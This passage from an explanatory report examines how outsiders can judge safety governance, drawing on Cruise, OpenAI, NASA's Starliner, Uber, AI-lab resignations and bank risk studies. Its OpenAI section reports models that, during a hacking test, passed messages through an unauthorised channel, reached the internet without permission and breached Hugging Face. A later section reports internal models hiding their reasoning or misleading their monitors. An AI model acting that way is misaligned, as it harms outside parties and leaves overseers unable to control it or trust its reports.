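In December 2024 GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business, citing the time and money needed to expand it and growing competition. Cruise had not resumed carrying passengers without a driver, so the new safety post was never tested by a dispute over a launch.

### The decisions before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, during an internal test of their hacking abilities. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report and METR published a 91-page study, according to Forlini's (2026) *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Both documents are mostly about the models. The record of what people decided is short and comes mainly from OpenAI's report.

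| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI staff knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw a model using an unauthorised channel to communicate, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI's accounts do not appear to mention any decision to stop |
| 27 June | Responders traced a security alert to a hacking test whose models were communicating in this way | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
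| 5 and 6 July | An outage led responders to a serious compromise of an internal service | They took the service offline and fixed the weaknesses they had found |
| 7 July | Leaders of the response did not yet understand the models' communication | OpenAI restarted its hacking tests |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a breach the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
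| 19 and 20 July | A new alert led investigators to evidence that OpenAI's models were responsible | OpenAI stopped the test and told Hugging Face |

The advice on 27 June may have seemed sensible. The models were taking a hacking test, so responders had some reason to expect suspicious activity, and stopping a long test wastes expensive computing time.

The restart is harder to defend. By 27 June, responders had worked out that the models were using an internal service to pass messages. Yet OpenAI reports that in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were not aware of this channel or its significance. So what one group of responders knew had not reached the people in charge of the next response about a week later. The team that saw the first signs in May apparently also failed to get the point across.

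OpenAI told METR that it had paused a number of tests while it investigated the outage, and it approved the restart on 7 July. The pause failed to protect Hugging Face because it ended before anyone had put together what different teams knew. If a company lets its safety staff stop a test but lets someone else decide when it resumes, the power to restart the test may matter more than the power to stop it.

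OpenAI connected the breach to its own models on 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended. The Decoder reported that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then.

Of the missed warnings, OpenAI conceded in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in its post of the same day it wrote that they "should have". By writing "should", OpenAI admitted that somebody got it wrong, not just that a better outcome was possible. Neither account appears to identify who gave the advice in June or who approved the restart.

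### Why the outside study could not fill the gap

METR's study has strengths. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, spoke in some depth with nine researchers, and examined about 1,300 records of the models' actions and reasoning. They took no payment, although OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000. When they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied more. Their interpretation of the models' motives also differed somewhat from the one in OpenAI's technical report, which suggests they did not simply adopt the company's account.

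OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records came from 7 July or later. This excluded the warnings in May, and although the period included the decision of 27 June, none of the seven agreed questions concerned what OpenAI's staff had decided. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs. METR had urged independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, according to The Decoder, but on these terms it could examine only part of the cause.

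OpenAI could also remove any non-public information, and it commented on the draft's structure, emphasis and tone. METR stated on the first page that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing further that was important to the conclusions. It also disclosed that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in had influenced some of its drafting choices. METR stands by its conclusions, and a reader can give them considerable weight on the models' behaviour, but they are not evidence of whether OpenAI's managers acted well or badly.

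OpenAI's technical report covers a longer period, from the spring to the response in late July, but the company wrote it about itself. CrowdStrike, a security firm, helped validate the main findings as an expert hired to assist OpenAI's outside lawyers. OpenAI says the report focuses on technical lessons and that it is still separately reviewing how it responds to such incidents, which is the review an outsider would most want to read.

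### What OpenAI changed

In August, OpenAI announced a rule that teams should pause an activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. This reverses the choice staff made on 27 June. The rule applies to the most severe alerts, which page people at any hour, and those people may end the experiment. OpenAI aims to send notifications within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity.

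In June the responders investigated, found that the activity was real, and advised letting the test run. If the new rule had applied and the alert had counted as severe enough, the same finding would have called for a pause, and staff would have needed a reason to continue rather than a reason to stop. OpenAI does not appear to specify who may excuse a team from pausing. If any research manager could grant an exception, the rule would lose much of its benefit.

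OpenAI also reports that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI improved the monitoring with hindsight and then tested it on an incident it already understood. An earlier alarm would also have helped only if someone had acted on it. People looked into the alarm on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, and the breach still happened.

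OpenAI's less conspicuous promise to "clarify decision rights for misalignment incidents", in which models act against their developers' intentions, may therefore prove more important. The plan covers who may pause or end an activity, isolate systems, impose containment measures, notify outsiders and approve a restart. This is the right list, since it includes the decision that went wrong on 7 July. In August, however, it was still a plan, and OpenAI had not published which positions would hold these rights.

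OpenAI has also not made clear whether the team that saw the signs in May told anyone senior, or whether the Safety Advisory Group knew before the restart. It is unclear what the Safety and Security Committee had heard by then, because the oversight a company spokesperson described to Fortune (2026) concerned only the review after the breach. If the committee had heard nothing, it could not have used its power to intervene in June. If it had heard about the messages, an outsider would want to know what questions it asked. A regulator could find out by requesting the committee's papers for May, June and early July.

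### NASA's report on Starliner

NASA's investigation of Boeing's Starliner capsule doesn't fit neatly into either column of the earlier table. NASA is a public body, but it was also Boeing's customer. It had approved the capsule and decided to launch it, so it was investigating its own choices as well as Boeing's.

Starliner carried two astronauts to the International Space Station in June 2024. Several thrusters failed as it approached, and for a time it could not fully control its movement, but it docked safely. NASA brought the capsule back empty that September, and the astronauts returned in March 2025 on a SpaceX craft.

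NASA's first mistake afterwards was in how it classified the event. Its rules class an event as a Type A mishap, the most serious kind, if it costs $2 million or more, destroys a crewed craft, or involves certain unexpected losses of control. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) reports that the costs reached about $200 million, a hundred times that threshold. Yet NASA did not declare a mishap until February 2026. In a letter published by the independent news site NASASpaceflight (2026), the agency's administrator, Jared Isaacman, wrote that concern for the programme's reputation had influenced the original decision.

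The label determined who would investigate. *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously* explains that a declaration soon after docking would have given NASA's safety office responsibility for the inquiry. Without one, the Commercial Crew Program, which had managed Starliner and wanted it to succeed, at first investigated itself. Members of NASA's safety panel concluded that the missing declaration also left it unclear, for far too long, who owned the risk and who could make decisions. Companies have similar labels. At Cruise, staff first classed the San Francisco accident as a minor collision and took about an hour and forty minutes to raise it to the top level. An outsider should find out who assigns the label and whether that person is responsible for the project under investigation.

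In February 2025 NASA chartered an independent team to examine the technical, organisational and cultural causes. The team finished that November, and Isaacman released its report on 19 February 2026. The report has more than 300 pages and makes 61 recommendations. Boeing influenced some of the redactions, which NASA says protect proprietary and private material. The Space Review noted that significant redactions remained. The redactions weaken the report more as evidence about Boeing's engineering than about NASA's own decisions.

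It is unusually frank about those decisions. NASA wanted two companies able to carry astronauts, in case one had to stop flying, and Isaacman accepted that this goal had influenced engineering and operational choices. More than 30 scheduled launch attempts had led to schedule pressure and fatigue. Witnesses described a widespread belief that the programme's managers could succeed only if Starliner launched. Scientific American adds that people outside Boeing and the programme felt excluded during the mission and had concerns about access to data. NASA had set up separate lines of authority for safety and engineering after the Columbia disaster, but these are of limited use if the people in them do not receive the information they need.

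The report also illustrates what happens when investigators stop at technical causes. Ten thrusters failed on Starliner's first uncrewed flight in 2019, and three on its second in 2022. Isaacman wrote that investigators of those flights often stopped at the direct cause, applied a fix or accepted the fault as unexplained, and sometimes misdiagnosed even the direct cause. NASA then put a crew on board in 2024 without fully understanding the risk. The earlier failures did not all have the same cause (in 2019, a software timing error had made the thrusters fire too much). A better inquiry therefore might not have prevented the thruster failures on the crewed flight, but it would have made it harder to launch without an explanation.

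Isaacman's position calls for some caution. New leaders can gain from a harsh account of their predecessors, and he had already argued that NASA relied too much on contractors. But he took office in December 2025, after the team had completed its report, so he is unlikely to have shaped the findings to suit his case. He also had no part in the decisions it criticised and little reason to protect the people who made them.

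There is also evidence in NASA's favour. While the astronauts were on the station, supporters of Starliner argued for bringing them home in it. Roulette reports that the meetings included yelling and behaviour that the investigators called unprofessional. NASA eventually chose the other spacecraft, although this considerably damaged the programme's reputation. So those who doubted Starliner could prevail, though the process was slow and ugly.

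### Checking a year later

Companies make their most generous promises in the weeks after an incident, so an outsider should note them and return about a year later. The outsider should first compare the written rule from before the incident with the current one. If the robotaxi company's vice president could release a service alone in March, the rule a year later should require someone else to agree. New training, new software and a new vice president may be useful, but they don't change who must approve a release.

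Boeing's record with Starliner shows why a vague promise is hard to check. After the first uncrewed flight, NASA reported that Boeing planned improvements in "its engineering board authority". A year later, an outsider could have asked what new decisions the board could make, and for an example of a launch or test it had changed. The 2026 report found that Boeing had still allowed the propulsion system to operate outside its qualified limits. The board may have gained no authority, or it may have had the authority and made a poor decision, but the promise was too vague for an outsider to tell which.

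How a company handles its next disagreement over safety is better evidence than the new rule it adopts after an incident. For OpenAI, outsiders could look for a severe alert after August 2026 and ask when staff received it, who paused the activity, who approved the restart, and whether that person had spoken to the team that raised the alarm. It would be especially informative to find a case where a research manager wanted to continue but could not. If OpenAI reports no severe alerts in a year, outsiders should ask how it defines one, because a company can also reduce its pauses by raising the threshold for an alert.

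Someone other than the company should confirm the answers where possible. NASA's inspector general, who audits the agency independently, found in a review published in mid-2026 that NASA was uncertain when Starliner would be certified to carry people (Howell, 2026, *NASA audit puts Boeing's Starliner under an even bigger microscope*). OpenAI has no similar official, so outsiders depend more on staff, the board committee and whatever the attorneys general choose to ask.

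Outsiders can check whether a schedule moves to keep a safety promise. In February 2026 Isaacman promised that no crew would fly on Starliner until engineers had understood and corrected the technical causes and fully qualified the propulsion system. NASA and Boeing had been discussing a crewed flight by the end of that year. Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule after an earlier mission* (2026) reported that by September they had postponed it until 2028 because the capsule needed further safety redesigns. So far the promise has held through a long delay, which schedule pressure did not allow before 2024.

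The same announcement, *NASA, Boeing Share Update on Commercial Starliner Development Plans* (Dodson, 2026), describes plans for additional crew missions and for certifying a new rocket to launch the capsule. NASA again has a schedule to keep and a second provider it wants to preserve, so the next crewed flight will be another test of whether safety concerns affect its decisions. As that flight approaches, an outsider should look for any engineer or safety official who objects, and find out whether the Commercial Crew Program can overrule the objection by itself.

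## Weighing resignations, warnings and staff testimony

NASA staff's doubts about Starliner became public because investigators recorded them. Most objections inside a company never reach an investigator, so outsiders learn of them only if someone who was there decides to talk. In the robotaxi example, the engineer who rode in the car in heavy rain could tell a journalist what no filing or policy would contain, for example that the vice president skimmed the memo on his way to another meeting, or that her manager took her off the next project after she objected.

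Insiders' testimony is most useful for events nobody recorded, such as the private conversation about GPT-4 Turbo that Mira Murati described under oath. But each insider sees only part of the company. An engineer, for example, might not know that the head of safety had ordered a second test.

### Who speaks and who stays silent

Outsiders hear most from people who leave angry, since those who leave content have little reason to speak publicly. They hear least from people who have a reason to keep quiet because of a contract or unvested shares, which they will receive only if they stay long enough. The amount of criticism a company attracts is therefore a poor guide to how much it deserves.

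Alder and Birch, the two invented robotaxi companies, each have 100 safety staff. At Alder, where teams fix faults before launch, five people think the company ignores safety, and three of them say so publicly because nothing prevents them. At Birch, where the chief executive overrules the head of safety, 40 people think the company ignores safety, but most have shares that vest next year, and only one speaks publicly. A journalist who counted public critics would wrongly conclude that Birch takes safety more seriously than Alder.

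In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements that barred them from criticising the company for life and from revealing that the agreements existed. Anyone who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, said the shares at stake made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth.

Kokotajlo later told Fortune that staff who tried to publish research on the risks of advanced AI faced a "chilling effect". He suspected that other safety researchers had left for reasons like his, but said he could not speak for all of them. When only one of several departing employees speaks publicly, outsiders can easily assume that the others left for the same reasons.

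### Ranking accounts by how far outsiders can check them

| Form of testimony | What an outsider can check | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Document written before an incident | Its date, its recipients, and its claims against later events | Someone may have picked it out afterwards from many warnings |
| Sworn statement | Other witnesses and company records | Hindsight, faulty memory, and lawyers' choice of questions |
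| Signed public statement | The person's job, interests and earlier statements | Vague wording, or legal limits on what the person may disclose |
| Anonymous report | The company's reply, and any documents the journalist quotes | Unknown jobs and motives, and several sources repeating one rumour |

A document written before an incident is the strongest evidence because its writer could not have shaped it to fit the outcome. Sworn statements rank second because lying under oath is a crime and the other side can question the witness. Signed public statements rank above anonymous accounts because signers risk their reputations, while anonymous sources risk much less unless their employer identifies them.

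The ranking orders accounts by how easily an outsider can test them, not by how likely they are to be true. An anonymous source who hands over a dated email may be more useful than a famous researcher who signs a vague letter. Any account is stronger if it includes a specific decision, a date, the person who decided, and something a colleague could confirm.

*New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (Nolan, 2025) describes a long compilation by two watchdog groups, much of which media outlets had already published. Such a collection helps readers find evidence, but repetition adds less than it seems to, because a complaint that appears in five places may still come from one person.

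### Robbie Miller's email to Uber

Robbie Miller, a manager in the testing operations of Uber's self-driving division, emailed a warning to seven executives and lawyers on 13 March 2018, five days before the Tempe crash. The recipients of the 890-word email included Eric Meyhofer, the head of the division. The Information obtained the email and published it that December.

Miller wrote that cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", usually because of the backup driver's behaviour or the technology. *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018) reports that several drivers did not seem to have been properly vetted or trained, and that managers rarely dismissed those who repeatedly broke the rules. The Verge's *Uber manager raised concerns about self-driving program just days before fatal collision* (2018) adds that one near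 collision was not properly investigated for two weeks. Nobody acted on another incident, in which a car mounted the pavement, until Miller raised it. He recommended putting two people back in each car, and argued that Uber could cut its fleet by up to 85 per cent without slowing development, because the cars already collected more data than it needed.

Outsiders can compare these claims with the later federal investigation, which supports most of them. The NTSB traced the crash mainly to the inattention of a lone backup driver. Miller was partly right about discipline. The division's rules made using a phone while driving grounds for dismissal, but it dismissed only half of the drivers it caught and retrained the rest. "Rarely" was therefore too strong, at least for that offence.

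His point about training fits the crash less well. The driver had completed the division's training course, which lasted at least three weeks, and the division had rewarded her for good performance in late 2017.

The accident figures are harder to reconcile. Miller wrote that a car was damaged "nearly every other day" in February, or about 14 times that month. The division's records showed 37 crashes and incidents in a year and a half, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit Uber's. But those records covered only cars driving themselves, while Miller may also have counted damage in manual driving. The division may also not have recorded every incident.

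A division of that size probably received many complaints, and after a crash people remember the one that came true. Miller's email is more convincing than most because, besides predicting an accident, he identified the weak point, the lone backup driver, and proposed a remedy that Uber adopted after the crash.

Miller got no direct reply except his own manager's assurance that someone would look into the issues, and he left Uber the same month, according to SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018). The five days between his warning and the crash were a short time to redesign a testing programme, but Uber could have suspended testing, as it did the day after the crash. There is no sign that any of the seven recipients considered and rejected his proposals. The division had no procedure that required anyone to answer him, so his warning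 could lapse without anyone deciding against it.

### Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI

Leike, who had led OpenAI's Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and explained why on social media. He had disagreed with the company's leaders about its "core priorities" for some time, and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns*). Wccftech quotes him as saying that his team had been "sailing against the wind" in the months before he left.

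Leike saw how much of the promised computing power his team got. His complaint about it is a claim about events that other people could confirm, as Kahn's sources later did. That makes it better evidence than his complaint about priorities, which is a judgement that OpenAI's leaders could dispute indefinitely. A dated request for chips and a written refusal would have been stronger than either, and would have belonged in the top row of the table.

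His statement is good evidence about resources but weak evidence about the authority to stop a launch, because he did not identify one that went ahead over his objection. He soon joined Anthropic, a competitor, which gave him an interest in how the two companies compared. That matters little for the claim about computing power, because people without the same interest supported it.

Sutskever resigned the same week and, according to Goldman and Kahn, expressed confidence that the AGI OpenAI built would be safe and benefit people. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can.) His statement is weak evidence that all was well at OpenAI, or that Leike was exaggerating, because criticizing the company could have cost him money. OpenAI's standard exit papers still forbade criticism that week, and outsiders do not know whether Sutskever had signed them.

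### Resignations in 2026

A run of public departures began in February 2026, when at least four senior people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within a week, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). The best known was Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team. He warned in a letter that "the world is in peril" and wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) notes that he did not specify why he was leaving. Sharma's job makes his letter worth following up, but it gives no example that an outsider could check. A journalist could ask him for one occasion when Anthropic put other priorities ahead of its values.

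Two people who left OpenAI were more specific, though neither had the job of reviewing launches. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher, resigned in February as the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of the robotics team, left in March over how OpenAI had handled its partnership with the Department of Defense, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026). Outsiders can confirm the advertising test and the partnership, and ask who approved them. They can learn something about OpenAI's priorities from both, but not whether its safety staff can stop a dangerous model.

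Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September drew far more attention. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was "acting responsibly" and that both were gambling with people's lives. Coxon had worked on training models, not on safety. He left after four months, two months before his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026).

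Giving up the shares is strong evidence that Coxon meant what he wrote, and it answers the suspicion that he was promoting Anthropic before its stock market listing. It doesn't make him right, and he still held shares in OpenAI, although he criticised both companies. Most important for an outsider, he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, which is some evidence in the company's favour. His fear that the race would force it to cut corners later is a forecast about its decisions.

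Two current employees supported his account of what people inside the company believe. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science (research on making AI systems behave as intended), put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 per cent. Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns* (2026) reports that Samuel Marks, another team leader, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that Hubinger also said Anthropic was "trying its best" but did not yet have a plan for making superintelligent AI safe. He considered the risk from current models low, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026).

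These statements deserve weight because both men signed them while they still had jobs to lose. They also suggest that senior staff at Anthropic can criticise its position in public, which is a point in the company's favour. But a company can let its researchers speak freely and still overrule them on a launch.

### Doubts about unreleased models

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (24 November 2026), Mills reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Her sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, said the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some models had hidden their reasoning or written misleading accounts of it for the people monitoring them. Staff disagreed about whether to keep future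 models for internal use or stop training new ones altogether, and some feared that executives would put profit before safety.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. The spokesperson also said Anthropic had delayed a recent model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, to improve security. In the replies Mills quotes, neither company denied that staff have these doubts.

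Two dozen is a large number of sources for a news story, so the account is unlikely to be invented or to rest on one person's grudge. But readers cannot tell from that number how many employees agree. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi, 2026) quotes LinkedIn figures that put the two companies' staff at about 16,000 in July, and some of Mills's sources worked elsewhere. Readers also cannot tell how many of the sources tested the models themselves and how many had heard about the tests from colleagues.

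In the open letter behind those figures, staff at several AI companies asked the US government in July to help build the means to slow AI development if it became necessary. About 10 per cent of Anthropic's employees and 3 per cent of OpenAI's had signed within a day or so. These counts are firmer, but they measure concern about the pace of AI, and they are minimums because some people who agreed will not have signed. Signing a letter about the whole industry alongside senior executives also takes less courage than criticising an employer's next launch.

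Mills's report can also support a more favourable reading of both companies. The models her sources worried about were still unreleased and staff were arguing about them, which we would expect if safety objections carry weight. We would also expect this if the companies were about to overrule the objectors. The next releases should help to show which reading is right. If either company launches one of these models, outsiders can ask what changed between November and the launch, and whether the people who had doubts about the model agreed with releasing it. The same questions apply to internal use, because the models that breached Hugging Face were running in an internal test.

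### What makes a reporting channel credible

Staff are less likely to go to the press if they have somewhere better to take a concern. A credible channel lets them report to someone outside the accused manager's chain of command, protects them when they do, and lets them learn the outcome. It also produces figures that outsiders can see. Miller's email to executives did not reliably meet any of these conditions. The executives ran the programme he was criticising, and only his manager answered.

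Anthropic promises in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* to keep a process for reporting possible breaches of the policy, anonymously or by name. California's SB 53 gives some employees of AI developers separate legal protection.

| Test | Anthropic's policy | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Can a report bypass the person accused? | Staff have a choice of recipients, and a director can receive reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer | Staff can go to the state's attorney general or federal authorities |
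| What protects the person? | A promise not to allow retaliation | A right to sue, with legal fees if they win |
| Does the person hear back? | The policy does not promise it | Large developers must send monthly updates on internal reports |
| Who sees the numbers? | The board, every quarter | From 2027, the attorney general must produce a yearly summary of reports to the state |

Anthropic's policy guarantees that a report about the Responsible Scaling Officer goes to someone on the board, but it doesn't guarantee this for a report about the chief executive, who makes the final decisions with that officer. SB 53 partly closes this gap by requiring large developers to share internal reports with their officers and directors every quarter, and to withhold each report from any officer or director accused in it.

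SB 53's whistleblower protection is limited to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a researcher like Coxon, who trained models, might not qualify. (California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report a breach of the law.) SB 53 covers reports to the authorities and to certain people inside the company, but not social media posts or interviews with journalists. The report must also concern a breach of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Anthropic's channel is similarly narrow because it covers breaches of the company's own policy. The company dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, so a researcher who thinks a launch is reckless may now have no breach to report.

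OpenAI's most important changes affect former staff. After Vox's report in May 2024, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and would not. The company removed the non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers and released former staff from them, except where both sides had promised not to criticise each other. That October it published its policy for raising concerns, which prohibits retaliation. The company also has an anonymous hotline.

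These were real concessions, but OpenAI made them only after journalists had exposed the agreements. Anthropic has gone further in writing by promising that no non-disparagement clause will stop anyone from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause exists. Neither company's changes remove the pressure of unvested shares, so an employee whose shares vest in March still has a reason to wait until April.

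Published counts of reports from staff would help outsiders only if they included some detail, because a rise may mean that staff trust the channel more or that there are more problems, as with Boeing's Speak Up channel. The number of reports that led a company to change a decision would be more informative, but neither AI developer appears to publish it.

### When a departure should change an outsider's view

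People often leave technology companies for better pay, a new start-up or a rest. A company with 40 safety staff, each with a 15 per cent chance of leaving in a given year, should expect six departures that year. If people decide independently, nine or more will leave about one year in seven, so nine departures are weak evidence of a problem. Twelve or more would leave only about once in 80 years. Real departures are not independent, though. Several people may leave together after a bonus date or follow a popular manager to a rival, so a cluster can have an innocent explanation.

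The departures from OpenAI in the summer of 2026 fit both explanations. Those who left included Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems; Joshua Achiam, who had led the mission alignment team; Sandhini Agarwal, a former leader of safety teams; and Chloé Bakalar, head of ethics. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) also reports changes among commercial executives, so safety staff were not the only ones leaving. None of these four departures, on its own, shows that OpenAI overruled anyone.

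Outsiders can learn more from the reorganisation around Heidecke's exit than from the exit itself, because they can assess the new structure without knowing why Heidecke left. OpenAI placed its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Her role combines building models with judging them. The change may give safety staff the early access to new models that they need, but they now answer to someone who also has research goals to meet.

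A departure should count for more when the person had the right to approve or stop launches, left soon after a dispute over a launch, and can name that launch. It should count for even more if a colleague who stayed confirms the account. If the successor has the same powers and the same access to the board, the company may have lost little more than one person's judgement. OpenAI named Saachi Jain interim head of safety systems while it looked for a permanent replacement. A candidate for the permanent post could ask which of Heidecke's decision rights came with it, and who would set the new head's pay.

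## What studies show about which signals predict safer conduct

Knowing that a head of safety has a veto, a protected salary and direct access to the board doesn't tell an outsider how much these arrangements reduce accidents. To measure that, researchers have to compare how often things go wrong at many companies with and without each arrangement. Robotaxi companies and advanced AI developers are too few and too new for such comparisons, so most of the evidence comes from banks, factories and chemical plants.

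Such comparisons can show that a practice predicts safer conduct without showing that the practice causes it. Suppose that among 100 robotaxi companies, the 50 whose head of safety reports to the board have half as many crashes as the rest. The reporting line may have prevented crashes, or cautious founders may have chosen it and also reduced crashes by keeping their cars off wet roads. A company that wants fewer crashes needs to know which explanation is right. An insurer can treat the reporting line as a sign of lower risk either way, at least until careless companies start copying it.

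### Risk officers at banks in the financial crisis

A bank's chief risk officer does a job similar to that of a head of safety, looking for dangers in deals that other executives want to make. *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) examines how 372 US banks organised this work in 2006 and how their shares performed from July 2007 to December 2008.

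The researchers could establish whom the risk officer reported to at only 85 banks, mostly large ones, whose shares lost 26 per cent on average. After allowing for size, capital and other differences, shares did about 24 percentage points better if the risk officer reported directly to the board, and about 28 points worse if the officer reported to the chief executive, than at banks with neither arrangement. On those estimates, $100 invested in an otherwise average bank would have shrunk to about $98 if the risk officer reported to the board, and to about $46 if the officer reported to the chief executive.

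The gap is very large, but it depends on 13 banks. Seven had a risk officer who reported to the board, and six had one who reported to the chief executive. If one of the seven had done 50 points worse, that group's average would have fallen by about seven points. Aebi and colleagues got similar results when they used profits instead of share prices, extended the crisis period or added other measures of governance, but these checks offer limited reassurance because they all rely on the same few banks. They also could not separate the effect of the reporting line from whatever had led a bank to choose it.

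Boeing changed its safety chief's reporting line from the chief engineer to the chief executive, and he also answers to a board committee. The bank study didn't test that combination separately, so it doesn't show that the change weakened him.

Some conventional signs of good governance did no better. Banks whose risk officer sat among the top executives did not have detectably better share returns. Banks with more independent directors, or more directors with finance backgrounds, did somewhat worse in several comparisons. Aebi and colleagues suspect that boards had pushed for higher returns before the crisis, encouraging the risks that later went wrong.

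### Rank, pay and an active committee

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied fewer banks over a much longer period. They built a yearly index of risk management from 1994 to 2009 for 72 listed bank holding companies, which held 78 per cent of the US banking system's assets in 2007. Four of the index's six components concern the chief risk officer: whether the company had one, whether that person was an executive officer, whether they were among the five best-paid executives, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two concern the board committee that oversaw risk: whether any of its independent directors had worked in finance, and whether it met more often than average. The index does not cover reporting lines.

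The main outcome was tail risk, the average loss on a company's shares over the worst 5 per cent of trading days in a year (about 12 days). Companies that scored one standard deviation higher on the index before the crisis had about 11 per cent lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008. From 1995 to 2010, the same difference in score was associated with 5 to 13 per cent lower tail risk, depending on the method. The average loss on those days was 4.7 per cent, so a reduction of that size would bring it to between 4.1 and 4.4 per cent.

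This effect is much smaller than the one for reporting lines, and more believable. The 13 per cent estimate comes from comparing each company with itself in other years, so a permanently cautious culture cannot explain it, but a temporary increase in caution could. After a scare, a bank may cut its risks and promote its risk officer at the same time. Ellul and Yerramilli ran further tests and concluded that this was unlikely to be the whole explanation, but they consider the two effects very hard to separate. Companies with higher scores also seemed to hold fewer risky mortgage securities, but that link disappeared once the researchers controlled more fully for company size.

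Only 40 per cent of the banks had a chief risk officer in 1994, but all of them did by 2008, at the height of the crisis, so having one no longer distinguished a careful bank from a careless one. The officer's rank and pay still could, since fewer than half of the banks had their risk officer among their five best-paid executives in 2009. The same will probably be true of heads of safety at AI developers. Once every developer has one, outsiders will learn nothing from the title and more from the officer's pay and rank.

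Companies with higher scores also had better share returns during the crisis, but not in other years. An investor who looked only at the calm years would have concluded that strong risk control had no benefit. Similarly, a robotaxi company that has run for two dry years without a serious crash has not yet shown that its safety staff make a difference.

The companies with the worst losses in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had lower scores than the others over the following decade, and their scores rose no faster. Aebi and colleagues found that banks whose shares did badly in 1998 tended to do badly again in 2007 and 2008, although the pattern did not appear in their smaller sample. Outsiders therefore have reason not to assume that a company has learned from an accident.

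All of these outcomes are losses to a bank's own shareholders, so a risk officer who prevents them protects the employer's money. A head of safety often protects people outside the company, such as pedestrians. Executives may listen more readily to the risk officer, so the bank studies could overstate what a head of safety would achieve at a robotaxi company.

### What staff think the company rewards

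Surveys of ordinary workers cover more of a company than the rank and pay of a few people near the top. In *Safety Climate in Industrial Organizations* (1980), the organisational psychologist Dov Zohar asked workers at 20 Israeli factories what their employers cared about, and found that their answers broadly matched how safety inspectors ranked the factories. Researchers now use "safety climate" to mean a workforce's shared view of how much priority safety really gets, especially when it competes with speed.

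At the robotaxi company, a survey might ask 30 mechanics what their supervisor would do if they kept a car with questionable brakes out of service on a busy Friday. If most expect a reprimand, they have learned that from experience, regardless of the company's values statement.

Such a survey is better evidence when researchers count injuries that happen after it, because those injuries can't have influenced the answers. If they question the mechanics in June but count injuries from January to May, a bad score may just reflect recent accidents. In a 2000 study of 53 work groups at one factory, Zohar measured climate first, and the scores predicted minor injuries over the next five months.

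*The Relationship Between Safety Climate and Safety Performance* (Clarke, 2006), a meta-analysis that pooled the results of many earlier studies, found only a weak overall link between safety climate and accidents. The link was consistent across settings only in studies that measured climate before the accidents. A second meta-analysis, *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne, Bergman and Arthur, 2010), found that climate predicted later injuries with a correlation of about −0.24, while earlier injuries predicted climate with a correlation of about −0.29.

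Together, these studies suggest that staff opinion helps somewhat to predict future injuries, but that accidents shape opinion at least as much. A correlation of −0.24 means that differences in safety climate account for about 6 per cent of the variation in injuries. That is enough to help an insurer set premiums across hundreds of factories, but too little for a job candidate to judge whether one factory is safe.

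Beus and his colleagues also found three things that help in reading a survey:

- Workers' views of management's commitment to safety predicted injuries more reliably than any other part of the surveys.
- The link weakened as the period for counting injuries grew longer, so an old survey is a poor guide.
- Some surveys included questions that overlapped with injuries themselves, which made the link look stronger than it was.

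A third meta-analysis, *Workplace Safety* (2009) by Christian, Bradley, Wallace and Burke, found that the climate shared by a work group was more strongly associated with accidents than any other factor studied, including workers' personalities. An outsider therefore learns more by asking several members of one team than by asking one person in each department.

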